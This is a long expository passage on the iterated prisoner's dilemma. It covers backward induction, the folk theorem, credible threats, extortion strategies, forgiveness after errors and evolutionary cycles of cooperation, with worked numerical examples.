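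Critics have mostly attacked the premise about rationality. After 98 rounds of mutual cooperation, Rose must still expect Bill to defect in round 99, even though he has never defected and his conduct suggests that he does not reason as the argument assumes. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the argument by reading its premises as claims about what the players would do if they reached that round, however they got there. On this reading, past cooperation is no reason to expect more of it. But the paper concedes that the argument has only limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

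Even a small doubt about the other player's strategy can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose Rose thinks that Bill probably always defects but might be playing tit for tat, and the game lasts 100 rounds. If she always defects, she earns 3 against a tit-for-tat player and 0 against a defector. If she plays tit for tat but defects in round 100, she earns 201 against a tit-for-tat player and −1 against a defector. The second plan is better if the chance that Bill plays tit for tat is more than 1 in 199, or about half a percent. If Bill knows that Rose reasons this way, he has a motive to act like a tit-for-tat player even if he isn't one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kreps and colleagues proved in 1982 that such doubts allow equilibria in which both players defect only close to the end, much as Alchian and Williams did in their 100 rounds. The encyclopedia adds that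 the same assumptions also allow very uncooperative equilibria.

Uncertainty about the length of the game blocks backward induction at its first step only if the players know of no upper limit on the number of rounds. If both players know that the game cannot go beyond round 1,000, they would defect in round 1,000 if they reached it, therefore in round 999, and so on back to the first round, even if they expect the game to end much sooner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a shopkeeper and a customer. The shopkeeper can make at most one sale a second and will not live for a thousand years, so the two cannot do business more than a trillion times, and by backward induction they should cheat each other today.

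A constant δ avoids this conclusion because it sets no upper limit on the number of rounds, but this is unrealistic because people die. A better reply is that backward induction needs a definite round to start from. The shopkeeper and the customer would both have to know on which day their chance of meeting again becomes zero, or too small to deter cheating, and each would have to know that the other knew it. People rarely know this much about when their relationships will end.

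Cooperation is possible when players don't know which round will be the last, but it isn't guaranteed. Swistak notes that players who care little about future payoffs are still left with inefficient equilibria.

### The folk theorem

When the end is uncertain and δ is high, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and so can a great many other arrangements. The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It concerns average payoffs per round, which are the expected total multiplied by 1 − δ. A pair of averages is feasible if some mixture of the four possible outcomes of a round produces it. For the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem is as follows:

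*Take any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than P. If δ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which the players earn exactly those averages.*

P is the lower bound because any player can secure at least that much by always defecting. To prove the theorem, suppose the players follow a sequence of moves that yields the chosen averages, and each responds to any departure from it by defecting forever. A player who departs gains in one round but loses the difference between the agreed average and P in all the rounds that follow. The expected number of those rounds grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

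Steady cooperation is one of these equilibria, but some of the others are very unfair. Suppose Rose cooperates in every round while Bill cooperates only in odd-numbered rounds, and any departure from this pattern is punished by permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, Rose can expect a total of about 5.8 and Bill about 24.7, compared with 20 each from steady cooperation. Rose would still do worse by defecting. If she defected in round 1, she would earn 3 in total. In an even-numbered round, when Bill defects, she can expect about 4.2 from that round onward if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. The arrangement is an equilibrium whenever δ is above about 0.77.

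Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than defection or exploitation, and a player stuck in a bad equilibrium cannot escape it alone. Economists face the same problem with firms that compete year after year. They cannot predict just from the firms' costs and customers' demand whether the firms will undercut each other or keep prices high.

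### Whether the threat is credible

A Nash equilibrium requires the players' strategies to be best replies only along the path that the game takes. Players who cooperate throughout never have to carry out their threats, so a Nash equilibrium can include threats that are not credible, meaning that the players would not want to carry them out. In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out such threats. It requires the strategies to be best replies to each other from every point that the game could reach, including points reached only after a mistake or a broken agreement.

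Two tit-for-tat players generally do not meet this standard. Suppose Bill defects in round 1 and both then follow tit-for-tat. In round 2 Rose copies his defection while he copies her cooperation. They swap roles in round 3 and keep alternating. The table compares tit-for-tat with two other strategies, giving Bill's move first. The last two columns give Rose's expected total from round 2 on, at δ = 0.9.

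| Both players use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rose follows her strategy | Rose cooperates in round 2, then follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 11.1 | 20 |
| **Grim trigger** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 0 | −1 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 18 | 15.2 |

Under tit for tat, if Rose retaliates, she earns 3 in round 2, −1 in round 3, 3 in round 4 and so on, for a discounted total of (3 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 11.1. If she overlooks the defection, Bill carries on cooperating and she earns 20, so by retaliating she loses almost half of what she could have had.

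This is no accident of the numbers. A player who retaliates against tit for tat is in the same position as one who sets out to exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. Retaliation is a best reply only if

(b − δc)/(1 − δ²) ≥ (b − c)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≤ c/b. Deterring defection requires δ ≥ c/b. Except when δ is exactly c/b, then, a future long enough to make the threat effective is also long enough to make carrying it out a mistake.

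How much this matters depends on the players. A computer program or an animal with an inherited habit retaliates whether or not doing so benefits it, so an opponent who expects retaliation should still cooperate. A person who can reconsider after a defection may prefer not to retaliate, and an opponent who foresees that has less reason to cooperate.

Grim trigger is Nash's strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Its threat is credible because once both players are going to defect whatever happens, neither gains by cooperating. For this to hold, a player's own defection must also commit them to defecting forever. If Bill defected but then went on cooperating until Rose responded, she would earn 20 by ignoring his defection and only 3 by punishing it.

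Grim trigger can also deter defection in some games too short for tit for tat to do so. It never cooperates again after a defection, so an opponent cannot profit by alternating between defection and cooperation, and only permanent defection has to be unprofitable. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger works when δ is at least 1/2, while tit for tat needs a δ of at least 2/3. However, a single defection, even an accidental one, ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

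Credible punishment can last as little as one round. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and otherwise switches. Suppose Rose and Bill both use it and Bill defects once. Bill earns T, so he defects again, while Rose earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, so both switch back to cooperation. Bill gains 1 from his first defection but loses 2 in the next round, which occurs with probability δ, so he is deterred if δ is at least 1/2, or c/(b − c) in general. Rose has no reason to spare him, because cooperating in round 2 while he defects would lower her payoff by 1 and delay the return to cooperation. But one round of punishment is not always enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defection gains 2 and the expected loss in the next round is only 2δ, so win-stay, lose-shift does not deter defection at any δ below 1.

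### Partners and rivals

Theorists use the term "partner strategy" for a strategy that makes cooperation the best reply. A partner strategy is never first to defect, and no opponent can earn more against it than R per round, the payoff of mutual cooperation. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified such strategies among those that depend only on the previous round, and called them good. He assumed that players care about their long-run average payoff. Against a good strategy, an opponent who pushes the other player's average below R also lowers their own.

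A rival strategy instead aims never to end with less than the opponent. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, worked out which strategies with one round of memory belong to each class. The definitions apply against any opponent, however many rounds it remembers. Most familiar strategies fall into one class or the other, as the table shows for the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

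| Strategy | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | neither | a defector earns 3 per round |
| **Always defect** | rival | it never gives the opponent anything |
| **Tit for tat** | partner | δ is above 1/3 |
| **Grim trigger** | partner | δ is above 1/3 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | partner | δ is above 1/2 |
| **Generous tit for tat** | partner if q is at most 0.63 | more forgiveness makes defection pay |
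| **Tit for two tats** | neither | alternating against it earns more than 2 per round |

Generous tit for tat forgives a defection, by cooperating in the next round, with probability q. A player who cooperates with it gives up c now and raises the chance of receiving b in the next round from q to 1. Cooperation is therefore a best reply as long as δ(1 − q)b is at least c, so q can be at most 1 − c/(δb), or 0.63 here. In a game without end, the limit is 1 − c/b, or 2/3.

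Tit for two tats is too forgiving to make cooperation the best reply. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) studies strategies that respond to the opponent's last two moves in an endlessly repeated game. To be a partner in the donation game, such a strategy must always cooperate after two cooperative moves, and may cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − c/b after two defections. After one cooperation and one defection, its probability of cooperating, averaged over the two possible orders, may be at most 1 − c/(2b), which is 5/6 when b = 3 and c = 1. Tit for two tats always cooperates after either order, so an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns an average of 2.5 per round, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. Gladstein's program Tester exploited this weakness in Axelrod's second tournament.

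If a strategy looks only at the opponent's last two moves, the opponent gains nothing by keeping track of anything other than those two moves. Glynatsi and colleagues used this to reduce the candidates for a best reply to 16 simple patterns of play, so a partner strategy of this kind doesn't have to be checked against every possible opponent. In the donation game, only two of the 16 need to be checked, permanent defection and strict alternation between cooperation and defection. Axelrod had to check the same two for tit for tat.

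No strategy can be both a partner and a rival when the expected number of rounds is finite. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, since otherwise it would be the first to defect. If the opponent always defects, this puts the partner b + c = 4 points behind, and it can never catch up because the defector gives it nothing. A rival cannot take this risk, so it never cooperates first. The conflict disappears only in an infinitely long game in which players care about their average payoff. A deficit of 4 points is 0.4 per round after ten rounds and 0.004 after a thousand, and it approaches zero as the game continues. In such a game, tit for tat is both a partner and a rival.

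A rival never cooperates first, so two rivals defect in every round and each earns P per round. A rival can earn more than P only against an opponent that cooperates first.

### Extortion

Until 2012, the obvious example of a rival strategy was always defect, which does badly against any opponent that retaliates. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered rivals that cooperate much of the time. These rivals guarantee their user a fixed multiple of the opponent's gains and make full cooperation the opponent's best reply.

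Press and Dyson considered an endless game and a player whose next move depends only on the last round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, written here as p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), with the player's own last move first. Let v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) be the shares of all rounds that end in each outcome. These shares depend on both players, but they always obey a rule that now bears Akin's name. A player cannot switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between, so over a long game the two kinds of switch are equally frequent:

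(1 − p(CC)) v(CC) + (1 − p(CD)) v(CD) = p(DC) v(DC) + p(DD) v(DD).

Moving everything to one side gives

(p(CC) − 1) v(CC) + (p(CD) − 1) v(CD) + p(DC) v(DC) + p(DD) v(DD) = 0.

Only the player controls the four numbers that multiply the shares. If the player makes them proportional to a combination of the payoffs in the four outcomes, the equation implies that the long-run average of that combination is zero, whatever the opponent does.

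An extortioner who wants three times the victim's gains chooses the combination *own payoff above P, minus three times the victim's payoff above P*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, P is 1. Dividing the combination's four values by 26 gives usable probabilities, as would any divisor of at least 13.

| Last round (extortioner, victim) | Extortioner's payoff − 1 | Victim's payoff − 1 | Combination | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next |
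|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C, C** | 2 | 2 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **C, D** | −1 | 4 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **D, C** | 4 | −1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| **D, D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the probabilities that Press and Dyson give for an extortion factor of 3. If the victim always cooperates, only the outcomes CC and DC occur. Akin's rule becomes (4/26) v(CC) = (7/26) v(DC), so both players cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, and the extortioner defects in the other 4. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the victim averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. These match the scores in the paper. The extortioner's score is about 2.73 above P and the victim's is about 0.91 above P, exactly a third as much.

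The victim has no better reply than full cooperation. Permanent defection would reduce both players' payoffs to 1, and any mix of cooperation and defection leaves the victim with less than 1.91, because the two players' gains rise and fall together. A higher extortion factor brings the extortioner more per round, up to a limit of 13/3, but it lowers the victim's payoff towards 1, which leaves the victim little reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 gives both players equal gains, and with a divisor of 5 the same method gives the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, which are those of tit for tat.

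Press and Dyson derived their result differently, using a determinant (a number computed from a table of numbers) that becomes zero when a player chooses probabilities in this way. The whole family is therefore called zero-determinant strategies. Some of these strategies fix the opponent's average score. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes holds any opponent to an average of 2. An opponent who always cooperates gets 3 in two thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, while one who always defects gets 5 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest. Players can fix an opponent's average anywhere between P and R, but they cannot fix their own.

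Whether extortion succeeds depends on how the victim makes decisions. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score, without considering the extortioner's aims. With an extortion factor of 5, all ten runs they show ended with the extortioner at its maximum of 3.94 and the opponent at 1.59. They had no proof that this always happens.

An opponent who understands what the extortioner is doing can refuse to cooperate. The situation then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. With an extortion factor of 3, refusing lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner is likely to give in and offer better terms, but not if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. Experiments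 on how people respond to extortioners are described later.

Two extortioners earn only P from each other. If each uses a factor of 3, the first player's gain above P must be three times the second's, and the second's must be three times the first's. The first player's gain must then be nine times itself, so it must be zero. Sooner or later the two defect in the same round, and since neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, both defect in every round after that.

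An extortioner fares no better against tit for tat. In an endless game, tit for tat keeps the two players' average scores equal, while the extortioner's strategy makes its own gain three times its opponent's. Both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero. "Dominate" in the paper's title therefore refers to a player's score relative to its opponent's. An extortioner outscores a compliant victim by almost two to one, but it earns 1 per round against another extortioner, while two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each. This difference matters when strategies spread through a population according to their total scores.

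## Mistakes, forgiveness and memory

Most of the results so far assume that players always do what they intend and always know what the other did. In practice, players make slips, where they fail to do what they intended, and misreadings, where they are wrong about what the other did. Boyd and Mathew (2021) call these execution errors and perception errors. If Bill means to bring Rose the cap he promised but forgets it, he has made a slip, and both know that he is at fault. If he posts the cap and the parcel gets lost, he believes that he cooperated and Rose believes that he defected. Cooperation is much harder to repair after a misreading like this, because the players have different accounts of the past.

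### How tit for tat turns one slip into a feud

In the table, two tit-for-tat players cooperate until Bill slips in round 2, and one of them slips again in round 5. Bold type marks the slips.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill, if he makes the second slip** | C | **D** | C | D | **D** | D | D |
| **Rose** | C | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| **Bill, if Rose makes the second slip** | C | **D** | C | D | C | C | C |
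| **Rose** | C | C | D | C | **C** | C | C |

After one slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 each earns an average payoff of 1 per round. A second slip ends the alternation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect from then on. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. These two slips are equally likely.

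A further slip during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts an alternation, and a slip during an alternation leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability. In a very long game with rare slips, the pair spends half its rounds alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The four outcomes of a round are then equally frequent, so each player averages (T + R + P + S)/4. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) report the same average in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. In the running example, it is 1 per round instead of 2. Making slips rarer does not raise the average, because it only makes each pattern last longer.

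Errors reduce average payoffs less in shorter games, but the threat of retaliation is also a weaker deterrent there. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the expected payoff in round t of the running example is 1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ. With ε = 1%, this is 1.98 in the first round, 1.36 in round 50 and 1.13 in round 100. A pair that expects to play ten rounds earns about 18.3 instead of 20, while a pair that expects to play 100 rounds earns about 133 instead of 200.

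These figures apply when mistakes turn defection into cooperation as often as the reverse. If mistakes only turn cooperation into defection, mutual defection never ends once it begins, and the pair eventually earns P in every round.

A misreading does the same harm to tit for tat as a slip. If Rose wrongly believes that Bill defected, she defects in the next round, he retaliates in the round after that, and they keep alternating defections.

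### Generous tit for tat

Generous tit for tat forgives a defection with probability q, so a feud between two players who use it ends as soon as either forgives. After a slip, the expected number of retaliations is (1 − q)/q, which is nine when q = 0.1 and one half when q = 2/3. This also works after misreadings, because the players don't have to agree on who started the feud.

Too much forgiveness makes defection profitable. The earlier limit for an endless game, 1 − c/b, holds only for the donation game. To find the general limit, it is again enough to check permanent defection and strict alternation. A permanent defector meets cooperation with probability q in each round, and gains nothing by defecting if

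qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

An opponent who alternates earns T in each round of defection, because the previous move was cooperative. In the next round the opponent cooperates and earns R if the player forgives and S otherwise. Alternation gains nothing if

T + qR + (1 − q)S ≤ 2R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The smaller of the two limits is the most forgiveness that still deters both permanent defection and alternation. In the running example, both limits are 2/3. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, q can be at most 1/2 to deter permanent defection and at most 1/3 to deter alternation. Against a player who forgave half of all defections, an alternating opponent would earn 3.25 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

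Most of the benefit comes from the first small amount of forgiveness. Let x be the share of rounds in which each of two identical players cooperates, ε the chance of a slip, and r the chance that a player cooperates after a defection, slips included. Then x = (1 − ε)x + r(1 − x), so x = r/(r + ε). With slips in 1% of moves, the average payoff is 1 without forgiveness, 1.83 when players forgive a defection with probability q = 0.1, 1.94 with q = 1/3 and 1.97 with q = 2/3. A player at the limit gives opponents no positive reason to cooperate, so staying well below it is sensible.

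### Contrite tit for tat

Tit for tat retaliates even against a partner who was only retaliating. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a remedy in 1986, contrite tit for tat, which separates justified from unjustified defections by giving each player a good or bad standing. Both start in good standing. The standing changes after each move:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects stays in good standing only if that player was in good standing before the move and the other was not.
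- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

A contrite player defects only when he is in good standing and his partner is not. Suppose Bill and Rose are both contrite players, and Bill defects by mistake and loses his good standing. In the next round, he cooperates and Rose defects. Bill regains his good standing by cooperating, and Rose keeps hers despite defecting, so both cooperate in the round after.

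The rule also makes retaliation credible, unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, because both players do better by following it. At δ = 0.9, counting from the round of retaliation, Rose can expect a total of 21 if she defects and 20 if she overlooks the slip. Bill can expect 17 if he accepts the retaliation, but only 15.3 if he defects once more and accepts it a round later.

Boerlijst and colleagues report that Sugden showed that contrite tit for tat is evolutionarily stable when slips are possible but rare, which means that once it is common, selection protects it against every rare alternative. It can also invade a population of defectors as easily as tit for tat can. Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations that started with populations of permanent defectors. Contrite tit for tat or close variants took over in 71 of 100 runs when the temptation payoff was low, and in 79 of 100 when it was high.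 The players in these simulations made slips but never misread a move.

The strategy fails when a player misreads a move. Suppose both cooperate but Rose believes that Bill defected. She defects in the next round to punish him. He sees an unprovoked defection and punishes her in the following round, just when she has gone back to cooperating because she thinks the matter is settled. To her, his punishment is a second unprovoked defection. The two alternate defections from then on and average (T + S)/2, which is 1 in the running example, no better than tit for tat. Each follows the rule perfectly according to their own record. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on conflicting historical narratives, describes the same deadlock between hostile parties, where neither will apologise because each thinks it is owed an apology.

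How well contrition works also depends on the partner's strategy. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, while contrite tit for tat was even better against players who had. Matches between contrite and ordinary tit-for-tat players suggest why. A contrite player who defects by mistake can restore cooperation by accepting one retaliation. But if the ordinary tit-for-tat player makes the mistake, the contrite player's justified retaliation provokes another defection, and the two keep retaliating. A generous player can end this cycle regardless of who made the mistake.

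### Settling disagreements about the past

Nobody has measured how often people misread each other, but Boyd and Mathew give reasons to think misreading is common. The costs and benefits of helping vary, contracts leave much unspecified, and people tend to judge their own conduct in their own favour. Boyd and Mathew also cite a sample of 92 joint ventures, only 32 of which were still operating after seven years, although joint ventures can fail for many reasons besides misunderstanding.

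Their remedy adds an arbitrator to contrite tit for tat. A player who sees an unjustified defection asks the arbitrator whether it happened. If the arbitrator agrees, the accused player falls into bad standing; otherwise, the accuser does. The player in bad standing then accepts one defection, and cooperation resumes. This works even when the arbitrator is wrong, because both players act on the arbitrator's version of events.

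The arbitrator must still be right fairly often, or complaining would not be worthwhile. Suppose errors are rare, Bill has just defected by mistake, and the arbitrator is right with probability a. If Rose overlooks the defection, she earns b − c in the next round. If she complains, she earns b when the arbitrator is right, because she defects while Bill cooperates, and −c when the arbitrator is wrong. Complaining is at least as good if

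ab − (1 − a)c ≥ b − c, or a ≥ b/(b + c),

which is 3/4 when b = 3 and c = 1. When errors are common, the greater danger is deliberate defection. Even if half of all intended cooperation fails, arbitration that is right 90% of the time is enough to deter it. Tossing a coin would not work, since the verdict has to be related to what the players did.

The model assumes that the neighbours know enough to judge, which is plausible in a village. Among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in Botswana, for example, people discuss disputes over food sharing as a group until they agree. The assumption is less plausible where only the two parties can observe what they do.

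### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, recovers from mistakes without relying on chance or keeping a record of blame. Nowak and Sigmund reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. When both players use it, each changes a move only if it earned P or S, so a slip leads to one round of mutual defection and cooperation resumes in the next.

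The same happens after a misreading, but one round later. Rose defects because she thinks she earned S. Bill then earns S and switches to defection, while Rose earns T and keeps defecting. Once both have defected, both return to cooperation, even if they don't agree on what caused the defections.

The table compares the four strategies when both players use the same one, with Bill's move first. It shows how many points the pair loses compared with steady cooperation if no further error occurs. The pair loses 2 points in each round with one defection and 4 in each round of mutual defection.

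| Strategy | After Bill slips in round 1 | Points lost | After Rose misreads Bill's move in round 1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | 2 per round, without end | CC, CD, DC, CD, … | 2 per round, without end |
| **Generous tit for tat, q = 2/3** | DC, then alternation until one forgives | 3 on average | CC, then alternation unless Rose forgives at once | 1 on average |
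| **Contrite tit for tat** | DC, CD, CC, CC, … | 4 | CC, CD, DC, CD, … | 2 per round, without end |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | DC, DD, CC, CC, … | 6 | CC, CD, DD, CC, … | 6 |

Win-stay, lose-shift loses more from each mistake than generous or contrite tit for tat, but unlike them, it exploits unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, the defection earns T and goes unpunished, so the player keeps defecting until another error occurs. In a very long game, the player defects half the time and averages (T + R)/2 = 2.5, while the unconditional cooperator averages 0.5. This exploitation stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and making it easier for defectors to invade.

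Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against permanent defectors. Against a defector, it earns S after cooperating and P after defecting, so it switches moves every round and cooperates every second round for ever. The defector averages (T + P)/2 per round. Steady mutual cooperation earns more than this only if 2R > T + P, which in the donation game means b > 2c. The running example meets the condition, since 2R is 4 and T + P is 3. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fail it, because 2R and T + P are both 6.

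A more cautious version cooperates after mutual defection only with some probability y. A permanent defector then receives cooperation in y/(1 + y) of all rounds, and gains nothing if y is at most (b − c)/c. When b is only 1.5 times c, y can be at most 1/2. Repair becomes much slower, because both players must happen to cooperate in the same round. With y = 1/2, it takes six rounds on average to get from mutual defection back to cooperation, instead of one. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) also found that versions that respond cautiously to mutual defection can resist permanent defectors, but that errors hurt them more.

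### What longer memory adds

A player who remembers more than the last round can wait to see whether a defection was isolated. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a single slip between two such players brings no retaliation. Even if Bill slips twice in a row, Rose defects once and both then return to cooperation. But, as shown earlier, an opponent can exploit this strategy by defecting every second round.

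Glynatsi and colleagues (2024) worked out how much a player with longer memory can forgive without allowing this. They studied reactive-n strategies, which base the chance of cooperating on the opponent's last n moves. For n = 3 in the donation game, a partner strategy must always cooperate after three cooperative moves. It must also make five repeated patterns of play unprofitable for the opponent. For each pattern, this requirement limits the player's average chance of cooperating across the three-move histories the pattern produces. The table gives these limits for b = 3 and c = 1 in an endless game.

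| Pattern the opponent repeats | Share of rounds with defection | Highest average chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **C, C, D** | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| **C, D** | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| **C, C, D, D** | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| **C, D, D** | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| **D** | 1 | 2/3 |

All five limits follow the rule that if an opponent defects in a share s of rounds, the player's average chance of cooperating can be at most 1 − sc/b. The opponent saves an average of sc per round by defecting, so the player must withhold the benefit b in at least sc/b of the rounds to cancel that gain.

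The rule is simpler still for players who count defections and ignore their order. Each defection among the last n moves must lower the chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb). At that minimum, an isolated defection, which stays in memory for n rounds, lowers the opponent's payoff by n × c/(nb) × b = c, the same amount the opponent saved by defecting. If b = 3c, a player with one round of memory must retaliate against an isolated defection with a probability of at least 1/3. With three rounds of memory, the probability can be as low as 1/9 in each of the next three rounds. Longer memory can spread the punishment over more rounds without reducing the total needed for deterrence.

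This may help explain a result from the same study. In evolutionary simulations with up to three rounds of memory, longer memory made players more cooperative when their strategies could respond to the order of the opponent's moves. It made almost no difference when strategies could only count those moves.

Players also need to remember payoffs if they learn by imitating others who do better. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, compared learners who know everyone's average payoff with learners who look only at the last round. A defector facing generous tit for tat earns b in the last round with probability 1 − δ + δq, and looks more successful than a cooperator whenever this happens. Cooperation is stable only if this probability is below one half, so q must be below 1 − 1/(2δ). With δ = 0.9 and b/c = 3, the limit is 0.44, compared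 with 0.63 for learners who know the averages. In simulations with the same b/c, cooperation fell from 52% to 37% when learners looked only at the last round. Remembering two or three recent payoffs recovered most of the loss.

### When a defection might be an excuse

Forgiveness ends feuds, but it also lets players exploit it by passing off deliberate defections as mistakes. Suppose Rose expects Bill to defect by mistake in ten rounds out of 100 and retaliates only if he defects more often than that. If Bill can avoid mistakes, he can defect ten times on purpose and gain 10 points. He need not be dishonest, since people who judge themselves leniently may sincerely believe their excuses.

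The safer strategies treat deliberate and accidental defections alike. Generous tit for tat forgives both equally often, and as long as q is below its limit, a deliberate defection loses more than it gains. Under contrite tit for tat, a defector can regain good standing only by accepting retaliation. At δ = 0.9, someone who defects on purpose and then acts contrite gains 1 but loses an expected 2.7. The disadvantage is that honest players lose just as much when they defect by mistake.

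Frequent errors make the problem worse, because they weaken the link between what a player does and how the other responds. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, cooperating instead of defecting raises the chance that a generous player cooperates next by only (1 − q)(1 − 2ε). In an endless donation game, the most forgiveness that still deters defection is therefore

q = 1 − c/(b(1 − 2ε)).

Players need more forgiveness when mistakes are more common, but they can safely give less. In the running example, the limit on forgiveness is 0.66 when 1% of moves go wrong and 0.58 when 10% do. It reaches zero when a third of moves go wrong, and beyond that point even strict tit for tat cannot deter defection. Boyd and Mathew, whose model includes only mistaken defections, likewise find that the limit falls from about 0.6 when errors are rare to below 0.4 when they are common.

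## How reciprocity spreads and collapses in populations

A partner strategy makes cooperation the best reply for anyone who meets it, but a population may not adopt one or keep it. Theorists study this by letting strategies compete over many generations. In most of their models, cooperation comes and goes because conditional cooperators displace defectors, become too lenient, and let defectors back in. How much of the time a population cooperates depends heavily on its size and on how often new strategies appear.

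### Evolution by imitation

Many of these models have no births or deaths. The members of a population of size N play the repeated game with one another, and from time to time a player compares payoffs with a role model picked at random. If the player earns π and the role model earns π′, the player copies the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(β(π − π′))).

The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0, a player has a 50% chance of copying the other strategy, whatever the payoffs. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) set b to 1 and mostly used β = 10. With these values, a player has a 73% chance of copying a strategy that earns 0.1 more per round than its own, and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 0.1 less.

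Occasionally a player ignores payoffs and picks a strategy at random. Theorists call this a mutation, as in genetics, although a person may do it as an experiment or on a whim.

When two strategies earn the same, copying is equally likely to go either way, so their shares of the population change at random until one disappears. This process is called neutral drift. In a population of N players, if a single newcomer's strategy earns the same as everyone else's, it takes over with probability 1/N, because each player is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everybody ends up using.

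### The cycle

The table shows the cycle in the running example, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Here, 1% of moves go wrong, and generous tit for tat forgives a third of all defections. Each row compares the expected total payoff of a lone newcomer in a large population with that of the players already there.

| Common strategy | It earns | Newcomer | The newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0.2 | Tit for tat | −0.9 |
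| **Tit for tat** | 18.3 | Generous tit for tat | 19.2 |
| **Generous tit for tat** | 19.5 | Always cooperate | 19.6 |
| **Always cooperate** | 19.8 | Always defect | 29.6 |

Tit for tat starts at a disadvantage in a population of defectors. It needs a cluster or some luck to reach the threshold above which it spreads, about 5.6% of the population when players make no mistakes. Once tit for tat has taken over, generous tit for tat can enter without an initial disadvantage, and it displaces tit for tat because it ends cycles of retaliation sooner.

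An always-cooperate strategy earns almost no more than generous tit for tat. If nobody makes mistakes, the two strategies always cooperate with each other and earn the same payoff, so always-cooperate can spread only by neutral drift. Drift has no preferred direction, but while there are no defectors, being too lenient doesn't lower a player's payoff, so selection doesn't reverse the drift.

To find the point at which defectors can return, ignore mistakes and suppose that a share x of the population plays tit for tat and everyone else always cooperates. All of them earn 20 per game. A newly arrived defector earns 3 from each tit-for-tat player and 30 from each of the others, so it does better than they do if

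3x + 30(1 − x) > 20,

that is, if x is below 10/27, or about 37%. The general turning point is x = c/(δb). If the conditional players use generous tit for tat instead, and forgive a third of defections, a defector earns 12 from each of them and begins to gain as soon as their share falls below 56%.

Defectors can spread at first and still die out. Unconditional cooperators lose far more to defectors than tit-for-tat players do, so defectors have fewer players to exploit as they multiply. Suppose the population is very large and strategies grow in proportion to their payoff advantage, as in the model of Brandt and Sigmund. If a few defectors arrive when 10% of players use tit for tat and the rest always cooperate, the defectors rise to almost 80% of the population, by which time fewer than 5% still always cooperate. Tit for tat then earns more than defection, drives the defectors out and ends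 with about 99% of the population.

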